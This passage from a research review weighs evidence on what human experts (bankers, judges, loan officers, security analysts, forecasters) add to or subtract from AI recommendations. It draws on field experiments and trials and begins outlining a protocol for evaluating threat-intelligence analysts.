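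The analysis of the second stage covers 130 customers who visited two branches in autumn 2021. For each of ten loans, they could invest 100 euros or keep it, and a lottery determined which decisions were paid out for real. They made each decision once alone and once after receiving advice. One group received the AI's advice. A second group received the advice that bankers working with the AI had given most often, and was told that it came from one banker who had used an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only that it came from a banker.

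The AI's advice and the joint advice were each right on seven of the ten loans. They differed on two, so each must have been right on one of those. The bankers therefore made one helpful override and one harmful one.

Customers, however, were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved. On the four loans where the AI's advice and the joint advice were identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker had been involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised uptake by 15.5 percentage points. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew she had used an AI. This suggests that they were responding to the banker rather than to the idea that two advisers are better than one.

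The bankers' judgment did not measurably improve the advice, but their involvement made customers more likely to act on it. A study that scored only the advice would have missed this effect. If it had scored only the customers' decisions, it might have credited the bankers with better judgment.

Higher uptake helps only if the advice is good. Suppose a banker's involvement leads customers to change 100 decisions to match the advice. If the advice is right in 70 of those cases, customers make 40 more correct decisions (70 − 30). If it is right in only 40, they make 20 fewer. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about unreliable AI.

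Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs in this experiment by 45%. However, they analysed the logarithm of the payoff, which gives great weight to near-total losses. If a default wiped out the whole 100 euros, 8 fewer defaults per 100 decisions would be enough to produce the 45% estimate, but would raise the average payoff by only about 8 euros per decision.

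### Randomising the power to override

Another way to measure what people add is to let a random half of them overrule the system. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) did this at a car parts retailer, in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*. Giving merchants this power reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall, although it raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it only for older ones.

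A trial of trade credit, in which suppliers let business customers pay later, had the opposite overall result. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises this experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020). All the lenders received an automated system's recommendations, and half had extra discretion to depart from them. Those with more discretion reduced credit risk more, especially for private clients without social media accounts.

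The amount of data available to the systems may help reconcile the two results. A new product has a short sales history, and a private company with no social media account leaves little public data. In both trials, discretion helped most where the system probably had the least data. Neither experiment varied the amount of data directly, so this explanation remains an inference.

Randomising the power to override measures the average effect over all cases, including those that people leave alone. Dividing that effect by the share of cases overridden gives the average effect per override. Suppose analysts who can override an alert scorer do so on 10 of every 100 alerts, and make 2 more errors per 100 alerts than the scorer does alone. Each override then adds 0.2 errors on average, which means that 6 of the 10 overrides are harmful and 4 are helpful. This calculation assumes that having the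 power to override does not affect the other 90 alerts.

### Loan evaluators with more or less information

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which loan evaluators saw limited or rich information about applicants, with or without the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators working with the algorithm made better decisions than evaluators or the algorithm alone, although the size of this synergy varied between the four conditions.

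Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the gains came from a few well-chosen corrections. Showing the rationale made evaluators' overrides more accurate without substantially increasing how often they disagreed with the algorithm. They did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. Overriding too often made decisions worse.

The article also reports that loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" recommendations. According to the paper's abstract, however, the experiment varied the information and the rationale and didn't test encouragement, so a bank that only told its staff to be more sceptical could not expect the same gains.

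*1 + 1 > 2?* describes a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Compared with decisions made by the machine alone, people reduced defaults only when they had both extensive information and explanations of the machine's reasoning. The evaluators apparently used the explanations to notice other facts about an applicant that they had overlooked, some of which could correct the machine's mistakes.

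Comparing people working alone with AI working alone does not show what people add to AI-assisted decisions. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) makes only this comparison. A lender randomly assigned 140,000 car-loan applications to human or machine underwriting, and the machine-underwritten loans earned 10.2% more profit.

### Admissions officers and two competing scores

The Dane County trial randomised whether a judge saw a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, instead randomised which of two scores admissions officers saw, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle.

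The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each application, the researchers randomly selected which model's score the officers saw. They could therefore test the effect of a higher or lower score without knowingly giving anyone a score from a worse model.

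Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to the officers' decisions, and that the data rule out an effect of more than about 1 percentage point.

Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1 percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

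The breakdown by the size of the gap between the two scores also needs care. For applicants whom the first model rated higher, the published effects have the opposite sign from the one that the admission rates beside them imply. Recalculating from those rates and combining both groups gives:

| Gap between the scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
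| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 points | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 points | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 points | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 points | 1.1 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 points | 1.5 |

The effect grows over the first three rows, which cover 87% of the applicants whose scores differed, and then disappears and reverses. The last row includes only 12 people who were admitted, so its result may be due to chance. There is still no steady pattern, but the officers may have been more sensitive to the score than the overall average suggests.

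Even complete insensitivity would not prove that the officers added value, because an independent decision can still be a bad one. A high value on Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues point out that officers may have given the score little weight, or given it weight while discounting small differences. The results are consistent with both explanations. The experiment also has no reference standard, because a university chooses a class for many reasons and no single list of whom to admit is correct.

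To show that people add value, researchers would need evidence that people resist wrong advice more than right advice. Suppose one analyst ignores the AI on every alert, while another follows it on 95% of the alerts it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. The AI's output affects the second analyst's decisions far more, but only she uses it well, because she rejects 50% of its wrong advice and just 5% of its right advice.

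### Why overrides are a selected set of cases

Most organisations will not randomise who makes decisions, but many store both the system's recommendation and the final decision. Comparing the cases that staff overrode with those they accepted gives a biased result, because staff choose which cases to override and the two groups therefore differ from the start.

To judge an analyst's overrides, it is useful to compare her decisions with the AI's on the same alerts. Suppose she overrides the AI on 100 of 1,000 alerts and is right on 60 of them. Each alert has only two possible answers, so the AI was right on the other 40, and her overrides prevented a net 20 errors. She was right on 810 (90%) of the 900 alerts where she accepted the AI's answer, but those are different alerts, so that higher accuracy doesn't show that her overrides were poor.

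Outcome censoring often makes that comparison impossible, so each of the following studies needs an assumption to replace the missing outcomes.

Even a complete record covers only the overrides that people chose to make. Analysts who are right about the 100 alerts where they are surest might not be right about the next 100.

### Sales forecasts and hiring

Sales forecasting avoids much of this problem because the same sales figure can be used to score both the computer's forecast and the person's. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose staff could adjust a statistical forecast. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Downward adjustments also helped more than upward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

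A likely explanation is that people make large adjustments when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when they are tinkering. Making the small adjustments larger would not necessarily help. A company might do better with the rule that helped in the demand-prediction experiment, which was to depart from the forecast only because of private information.

Scoring both forecasts this way assumes that the forecast doesn't affect sales. If a planner lowers a forecast from 120 to 100, and the company then stocks and sells 100 units, her forecast looks perfect even if 120 customers wanted the product.

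Hiring records pose a harder problem, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. After the companies introduced the test, new staff stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

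The researchers then compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few. If exceptions reflected useful private information, the hires of managers who made more of them should have stayed longer. When the groups of applicants were similar, those hires left sooner. This comparison assumes that managers who make many exceptions don't face weaker applicants or harder vacancies because of differences that the records don't include.

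Some green applicants whom managers passed over got a job at the same company later, so the researchers could see how long they stayed. They stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. They may not represent everyone whom managers passed over, but this result is consistent with the other evidence.

### Judges who receive similar cases

Many courts assign cases by a rota or by who is on duty. This assignment is called quasi-random because courts don't deliberately randomise it, but it has little to do with the details of a case, so each judge receives a similar mix. Researchers can then use the outcomes of people whom lenient judges released to estimate what would have happened if people detained by stricter judges had been released.

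Suppose three judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants, and researchers count how many of those released commit a new crime before trial.

| Judge | Released | New crimes among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 110 |
| B | 800 | 140 |
| C | 900 | 170 |

Each additional 100 releases adds 30 people who reoffend. If the pattern continues, releasing all 1,000 defendants would lead to 200 reoffending. Judge A's 300 detained defendants must therefore include 90 who would have reoffended (200 minus the 110 among those released). Detaining 300 people at random would have caught only 60, so Judge A can tell to some extent which defendants would reoffend.

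Researchers can assess what the judge adds beyond an algorithm by repeating the estimate for each risk score and calculating how many people would reoffend if the algorithm released the 700 with the lowest scores. If 95 of them would reoffend, the algorithm does better than Judge A. Keeping the number of releases the same avoids mistaking a difference in leniency for a difference in skill.

The weak point is the extrapolation from 900 releases to 1,000, because no judge released the last 100 people and they may be much more dangerous than the pattern suggests. The estimate is more reliable when some judges release nearly everyone. It also requires each judge's cases to be comparable, which researchers can partly check by comparing ages, charges and criminal records.

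*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used quasi-random assignment to study bail judges who could override an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those judges did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which an average across all the judges would have hidden. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant private information and to react less to striking events.

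Overrides can also affect some groups more than others. Lee and colleagues describe Albright's study of a Kentucky reform that set a default bail decision based on risk scores. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

### Loan officers and an AI lender

Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied overrides at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let an AI system decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought back loan officers after regulators capped interest rates and competition increased. The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned loan officer meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

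For loans approved in 2024, the researchers calculated what the AI's terms would have earned and compared this with the actual profit. The officers' terms earned more on average, but the difference varied widely between loans, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent.

Officers added more when they recorded private information, such as family support for the borrower or an explanation of a lawsuit. This was associated with 0.2 to 0.45 percentage points more profit, depending on the kind of information. Hometown ties with a borrower, pressure to approve more loans and weak supervision of the staff who prepared applications were each associated with 0.6 to 1 point less. Officers also did worse at the busiest hours and around national holidays. Some of the useful information may come from knowing where to look. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu,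 2022) found that loan officers use striking figures as "red flags" to decide where to ask further questions.

The positive average is weaker evidence than it appears. It covers only approved loans, so it leaves out the borrowers, good and bad, whom officers rejected. Most of the difference in profit also came from loan size. Suppose the AI recommends lending 200,000 yuan, the officer lends 300,000, and the loan earns 10%. The officer appears to have added 10,000 yuan, but an officer who increased every loan would also appear to add profit as long as most borrowers repaid. The calculation also assumes that borrowers would have behaved the same way on the AI's terms.

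Random assignment helps with comparisons between officers. Chance largely determines whether a borrower and an officer come from the same town, so the lower profit on loans where they do probably reflects the officer's leniency. The effect of an officer's written comments is harder to isolate, because she may write more about applicants who already look promising.

In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Officers' private information then added more to profit, and personal ties and targets did less harm, but fatigue and overreliance on their own judgment did more. A person's contribution therefore also depends on how the employer evaluates her.

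### A fault that showed staff the wrong scores

A technical fault can create a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control vary the advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a fault made the system show wrong scores for some calls. The researchers could later work out the correct scores.

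This let them compare calls where staff saw similar scores but the correct scores differed. If staff had relied on the displayed score alone, they would have investigated these calls at about the same rate. Lee and colleagues report that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The comparison assumes that the fault did not mainly affect calls that staff would have handled differently anyway. A wrong score here means one that differs from what the tool should have shown, whether or not it was wrong about the child. Staff may also notice a fault in the data, which they can check against a family's records, more easily than an error the model makes when it works as designed.

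Staff at the same hotline also made decisions fairer. In a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, described by Lee and colleagues, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9%. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this effect.

### Where field and laboratory results differ

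In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The hotline staff did better than these participants. They hear the caller and can consult a family's records, so they have information to check a score against.

The findings on anchoring also conflict. Laboratory participants who see an AI's answer immediately tend to move towards it, yet the admissions officers showed no clear pull towards the higher score. Lee and colleagues suggest that the officers' experience, the essays and recommendation letters, and the university's description of the score as a rough guide may have protected against anchoring. Lee and colleagues didn't vary any of these, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

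Field and laboratory results agree more closely on where people help. The fact-checkers improved on the AI when it was uncertain, and the inventory players departed most from the AI's orders after sudden changes in demand. Merchants helped with growing products, and forecasters helped when they made large adjustments. In both settings, people also made results worse by changing too many of the system's ordinary decisions.

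The evidence on explanations is less consistent. In the laboratory experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed, people with an AI that explained its answers did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone, unless they also learned the outcomes. In the microloan experiment, explanations helped people who had extensive information about each applicant. Loan evaluators can compare an explanation with an applicant's file, whereas many laboratory participants see little beyond what the AI used. An experiment that varied explanations, background information and outcome feedback on the same task could test whether this accounts for the difference.

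## What studies of security and intelligence analysts have measured

Security analysts who sort alerts decide one case at a time, as loan officers and hotline staff do. Other analysts produce threat intelligence by turning evidence about attackers into advice that someone else will act on. Both kinds of work can involve AI, and what a person adds may differ from one step to the next.

### From raw evidence to a recommendation

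Suppose an employee opens an attachment that installs malicious software, and the software copies files to an outside server. The organisation's monitoring tools record traces of the attack. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts share what they learn from such an attack. They separate the attacker's traces from normal activity, match the attacker's behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques, remove details that would identify the victim, and convert the result into a format that other organisations' software can read. Analysts at those organisations then check the report, judge whether it matters for their own systems, and decide how to respond.

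A recommendation can depend on one judgment. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre rates the chance that attackers will exploit a software flaw. Its staff answer ten questions, such as whether attack code is available, and add up the points. A total of 19 to 27 means a medium chance, and 28 or more means a high one. Expecting attacks soon is worth 3 points and not expecting them is worth 1, so that answer alone can move a flaw from 26 points to 28, and from medium to high. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, an industry project, instead uses machine learning to predict which flaws attackers will exploit.

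Much of the work of producing and sharing threat intelligence is still manual. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 people at five organisations who do this regularly. Five of them used machine learning and three used language models. Seventeen said it was hard to avoid exposing sensitive information, and 13 had trouble separating signs of an attack from normal activity. Respondents saw these tasks as good candidates for AI but doubted its reliability.

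Vasan and colleagues also tested three recent language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed attacks. Two analysts independently labelled the evidence and then settled their disagreements. The models separated malicious traces from normal activity better than fixed rules did, but they found only a fraction of the traces the analysts had labelled. The researchers conclude that an expert must review each step. The study has an AI-alone arm and a reference standard, but no analysts reviewed the models' output. A reviewer could improve the results by finding traces the models missed, but the study doesn't show whether one would.

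### Microsoft's trial with professional analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compares people working with and without AI, and also reports how accurate the AI was alone. The AI is a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files). Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was evaluating a product it intended to sell.

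The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which expert graders had found 11 to be malicious. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- **Control:** analysts saw the emails in random order, without AI.
- **Aware:** analysts saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue.
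- **Blind:** analysts saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but nobody told them that an AI had sorted them.

The blind group makes it possible to separate the benefit of sorting the queue from the benefit of the AI's advice.

The AI made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a false explanation. As a result, the AI missed one of the five malicious emails in each analyst's queue and wrongly flagged one of the 20 harmless ones. Bono reports that these error rates are close to Microsoft's internal measurements of the product.

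We can calculate a human marginal value from the paper's accuracy figures for each type of email, though the paper doesn't report one. The table shows the average result for a queue of 25 emails. In the last row, the AI closes the emails it classifies as harmless and analysts review only the five it flagged, which is how Microsoft's product works.

| Who decides | Malicious emails caught, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 20 | Accuracy |
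|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 92% |
| Analysts without AI | 4.1 | 7.1 | 68% |
| Analysts with AI, all emails | 4.1 | 3.2 | 83% |
| Analysts with AI, flagged emails only | 3.5 | 0.5 | 92% |

When analysts judged every email, the AI raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, but they were still about 9 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. Their marginal value was negative because they raised more false alarms than the AI alone. The scoring gave them some reason to do so, since they earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and only one for a harmless email. But even under that scoring, the AI alone would earn 35 of the 40 available points, and analysts with the AI would earn 33.

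Analysts who review only flagged emails remove about one false alarm and let through about one malicious email for every two queues. Their accuracy is the same as the AI's, so their marginal value is close to zero. It is negative if missing a malicious email is worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, as in the experiment's scoring, reviewing the flagged emails helps only when more than half of them are false alarms.

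The paper's main result is for the original emails, without planted errors. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of malicious emails caught with the share of alarms that are correct, up to a maximum of 1. Analysts without AI scored 0.53 and analysts reviewing the AI's flagged emails scored 0.93, which Bono reports as a 77% improvement. The AI alone scored 1. Every email it flagged was malicious, so the analysts could only change the result by dismissing a real threat, which they did 12% of the time.

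Bono also reports that analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of this gain came from the AI closing harmless emails so that analysts didn't have to read them. This saves a lot of labour, but that part of the gain reflects the benefit of taking people out of most cases, not what they contribute to the rest.

When the AI wrongly called malicious emails harmless, analysts who saw its verdicts missed 46% of those emails, compared with 17% for the control group. On emails the AI flagged as malicious, their accuracy did not differ detectably from the control group's, so Bono concludes that they were not simply approving its verdicts on those emails. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

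Bono recommends letting the AI close emails it considers harmless, because analysts tend to agree with it on those. Whether this is a good idea depends on how harmful a miss is, since analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses. In an average queue, reviewing the 20 emails that the AI considered harmless would catch about 0.5 malicious emails and add 2.7 false alarms. Leaving aside analysts' time, the review is worthwhile if missing a malicious email is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

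These figures could overstate what analysts add, because the planted errors used emails that the AI had actually judged correctly, and emails that fool the AI may also be harder for people. The figures could also understate what analysts add, because the analysts had no private information. They worked from saved files and couldn't ask the recipient whether she was expecting an invoice.

Bono cites an earlier Microsoft trial, by Edelman and colleagues (2024), as evidence that AI assistants make security work faster and more accurate. Those gains show that AI helps people do the work, but not how much people add to what the AI could do alone.

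### Agreement with a recommendation

van Gerwen and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to threat intelligence when they think it comes from an AI. They gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch centre, each with a recommendation labelled as coming from a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students disagreed more often when the label said AI, although they didn't consider the AI more biased. Students with more security expertise were more likely to agree with the recommendations, whichever label they carried.

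The experiment mainly measured agreement, so it doesn't show whether the label made decisions better or worse. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and call for experiments with experienced professionals. They also describe an earlier experiment by Whyte, in which experts given the same information were averse to an algorithm's assessment of a cyber conflict unless they believed people were involved. Like the German bank's customers, these experts responded to a person's presence as well as to the content of the advice.

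*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a design that can measure accuracy. Cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identify aircraft as friendly or enemy, see advice labelled as human or AI, and can then change their answer. The researchers randomise whether the advice is correct, so they can count helpful and harmful changes separately. Four of the eight types of advice are wrong, so the results would need reweighting to apply to a more accurate system.

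*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) records a "decision reversal" whenever a participant changes their first judgment of a security alert after reading the AI's explanation. To tell whether the explanations improved participants' judgments, researchers also need to know which changes were right.

### Students with and without language models

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two groups of master's students on six security tasks, including recognising phishing and interpreting suspicious logins. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any language model they liked. The group with AI generally did better on the easier questions. On a question about a harmless message, 88% of students with AI answered correctly, compared with 18% of those without. On one of the hardest questions, several students with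 AI chose the wrong defence.

The focus groups were exploratory, and the researchers did not intend the results to represent a wider population. The groups were so small that 18% means two people. No whole number of people out of ten gives 88%, so some of that group probably didn't answer. The study had no AI-alone arm, although the researchers could have put most of the questions directly to a language model.

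### Giving analysts less information

*The Insider Threat to Cybersecurity* (Kelly, 2017) tested whether analysts make better decisions with less information. The 48 participants had top secret clearances and training in insider-threat analysis, the work of identifying employees who might misuse their access. They judged official training scenarios, alone or in teams, with different amounts of information. The experiment did not test an AI adviser.

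The amount of information had little effect on accuracy. This could mean that the extra information wasn't useful, or that participants didn't use it well. Teams were slightly more accurate than individuals but took much longer.

Participants were much better at recognising guilty employees than innocent ones. When the evidence pointed to innocence, they did only slightly better than chance. The analysts in Microsoft's trial had a similar weakness. Without AI, they were right on 82% of the malicious emails that the AI had identified correctly but only 65% of the harmless ones. This weakness matters because an analyst who reviews an AI's alerts adds value largely by recognising false alarms.

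### People and AI in a hacking competition

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied how people divided security work with an AI assistant. In a 24-hour university competition, teams earned points by solving 17 new security puzzles. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages from their chats with the assistant. Most participants were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a competition.

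Many participants planned to collaborate with the assistant but handed it whole tasks as time pressure grew. Handing over tasks worked better for experts, who gave the assistant more technical detail. Less experienced participants often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer. Some beginners, however, used the assistant to learn what they needed and solved puzzles they couldn't otherwise have attempted.

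The researchers also ran AI agents on the same puzzles without human help. They tried each of four agent designs with each of three Claude models. The best combination cost about $96 to run and earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second in the competition.

This is an AI-alone arm with a clear reference standard, since each puzzle has a hidden code that proves a team has solved it. But the difference between the agents' scores and the teams' scores isn't a human marginal value, because the teams used a chat assistant that couldn't plan and use tools in the ways the agents could. Choosing the best of 12 combinations after the competition also overstates the performance a team could expect from an agent chosen beforehand.

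The comparison helps explain where the teams went wrong. Participants blamed the assistant for poor reasoning and invented facts, and their trust in it fell. Tang and colleagues conclude that people's poor instructions were often the bigger problem, because the agents wrote their own instructions and avoided many of the same failures. People's complaints about an AI may therefore be poor evidence of what limits their joint performance. People could still contribute, because they could manage some puzzles that were difficult for the agents.

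### What simulated analysts can test

Professional analysts are hard to recruit, so some researchers replace them with software. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated analysts to classify network activity as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. An AI assistant learned from the information they had requested in past cases, such as packet counts or connection times, and suggested information for new ones.

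One study tested simulated analysts alone, an AI assistant alone and the two together. On two public datasets, the assistant raised the analysts' F1 scores by 2.5% and 9%. In about 15 cases, it led them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The simulated analyst accepted a suggestion only if it increased confidence in the classification. A real analyst might ignore a useful suggestion because she was tired, or accept a bad one because the deadline was close. She might also know that the company had just installed a new server. The simulation included none of this, so its results describe how two pieces of software work together.

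Singh and colleagues also tested the assistant on 13 people who weren't security analysts. When participants saw only the information the assistant had selected, instead of everything available, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. This study had no AI-alone arm. Kelly's trained participants gained little from having less information. The choice of what to remove may matter more than the amount, but the two experiments also differ in their participants and tasks.

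Simulation is better suited to checking a measure, because researchers know the true figure in advance, which they don't with real people. If they program a simulated analyst to correct 9 AI errors and change 5 right answers to wrong ones, the marginal value is plus 4, and a scoring method that gives any other figure is wrong.

Li and Nakahara (2026) state in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* that their simulation tests measures, not people. An AI proposes charts of data from a semiconductor factory, and a simulated analyst accepts, rejects or changes them. The researchers set how much the analyst knows and how readily it accepts proposals. Their measure of overreliance rose as they made the analyst more accepting, as it should.

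The simulated analyst and the AI showed synergy, meaning they did better together than either did alone, in 34.7% of the settings tested. This happened most often when the simulated analyst knew none of the sensors that mattered. The gain in those cases must have come from something other than that knowledge, such as searching through more charts, so synergy doesn't prove that the analyst has expertise. The result also depended on how the researchers scored the charts, and a different weighting raised the share of settings with synergy to 67%.

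### People and models on geopolitical questions

The large study that comes closest to testing intelligence work is a forecasting trial funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system that combines human forecasts with those of statistical models. From April to November 2019, participants made forecasts on 398 questions about subjects such as conflict, disease and oil prices. The actual outcomes served as the reference standard. The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, not intelligence analysts.

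The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to see historical data, data with a model's forecast, or data with models they could adjust. A separate evaluation team ran a control group of 538 people, who saw no charts or model forecasts. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to each possible outcome. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 0.18.

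SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065, and the best method using only the control group scored 0.3398. That is an improvement of about 10%, but most of it didn't come from adding the models' forecasts:

| Change from the best control method | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Better method of combining the control group's forecasts | 31% |
| Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own participants | 66% |
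| Adding the models' forecasts to the final average | 3% |

SAGE used forecasts from both its own participants and the control group, so it had about twice as many people as the method it beat. Some of the benefit from its participants may have come from the models, because many of them had seen a model's forecast. On the questions where SAGE's strongest model was available, groups who could see model forecasts had Brier scores about 6% better than groups who couldn't, but the difference could be due to chance. Seeing the forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones.

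On 153 questions, the two main models alone did slightly better than a simple average of human forecasts, but slightly worse than the best method of combining forecasts from people who hadn't seen a model. People and models tended to do well on different questions, and combining their forecasts produced small gains. A well-weighted crowd therefore probably had a positive marginal value over these models, but this doesn't show that a single analyst would.

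SAGE's main models extrapolated from past figures, but most questions had no suitable data series. Language models can use news reports to forecast elections or wars, so the 2019 results can't show how people compare with AI in 2026. The later experiment with good and poor forecasting assistants can't show this either. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on combining human and AI forecasting, concludes that AI still underperforms where data are scarce or conditions are complex and uncertain. That conclusion may not hold for the newest models, because published studies often test models at least a year out of date.

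An up-to-date comparison would need people and current models to answer the same forecasting questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Otherwise, a model may have learned the outcomes from its training data.

### The evidence on analysts' marginal value

The table shows what each of the main studies can contribute to an estimate of human marginal value.

| Study | AI-alone arm | Reference standard | Participants |
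|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Yes | Expert graders | 167 professional analysts |
| van Gerwen and colleagues | No | None for the main measure | 57 students |
| Pekaric and colleagues | No | Expected answers | 21 students |
| Kelly | No AI | Training scenarios | 48 people with relevant training |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes, with different AI systems | Puzzle solutions | 41 competitors, mostly students |
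| Vasan and colleagues, model tests | Yes | Labels by two analysts | None |
| Singh and colleagues, simulation | Yes | Dataset labels | Simulated |
| Singh and colleagues, user study | No | Dataset labels | 13 non-experts |
| Li and Nakahara | Yes | Result of a statistical analysis | Simulated |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Yes | Later events | 1,085 online workers |

Only Microsoft's trial supports an estimate of what professional analysts add to a particular AI system. The estimate is negative when they judge every email and about zero when they review only flagged ones. It applies to outsiders making quick decisions about phishing and depends partly on planted errors, so it shouldn't be used to predict what an analyst would add if she knew her organisation and had an hour to investigate an intrusion.

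None of these studies randomly varied whether professional analysts had private information while working with an AI. There is some evidence that analysts might use such information badly. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe an experiment by Pedersen and Jansen in which intelligence students and professionals gave secret information more weight than open sources, though not on simpler problems. An analyst who trusts weak evidence because it is secret could override a correct AI recommendation.

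The studies also don't measure the effects of analysts' recommendations. If an analyst advises a company to patch a flaw and no attack follows, her advice may have prevented one, or nobody may have planned to attack. Forecasters in the SAGE trial didn't face this problem because their forecasts were unlikely to change an election or the price of oil.

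## A protocol for threat intelligence

A security team that wants to know what its analysts add to an AI system can combine designs from radiology, courts, forecasting and inventory control. The protocol proposed here has an offline study of past cases and a live study of everyday, low-risk alerts. Researchers have used most of its parts separately, but nobody has tested the whole protocol.

### Why this work is hard to measure

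van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *To Know What You Do Not Know*, describe threat intelligence as a workflow shared by people and AI systems. At each step, analysts combine findings from machines and colleagues, often without access to the data behind them. Suppose an analyst reports that criminals are about to attack a supplier, and an AI system that reads online forums reports the same. A colleague who must decide whether to cut off the supplier may not know that both findings rest on a single forum post.

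The chapter lists several obstacles to evaluating such a workflow. Often nobody knows the right answer. Existing test methods assume that information is complete, correct and from known sources, but real intelligence may be partial, censored or deliberately false. Researchers also lack good methods for measuring bias in analysts' decisions. Testing each component separately doesn't show how an AI system's errors affect the person who handles its output.

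Real attacks are rare, so a random sample of 600 alerts may contain only a handful. Outcomes can take months to emerge, and some stay secret. Few people have the skills to take part in a study, and their time is expensive. Attackers change their methods when defenders learn to recognise them. Finally, an AI system's training data may include the published account of a past attack, which would make its assessment of that attack look better than it should.

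The table shows what the protocol borrows from other fields to deal with these problems.

| Source field | Feature | Problem it solves | Change needed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Several conditions for each reader | Differences in skill between people | Each analyst sees a case only once, because intrusions are memorable |
| Radiology | Clinical history shown or withheld | Telling a lack of information from poor use of it | Staff travel, planned maintenance and similar facts replace the history |
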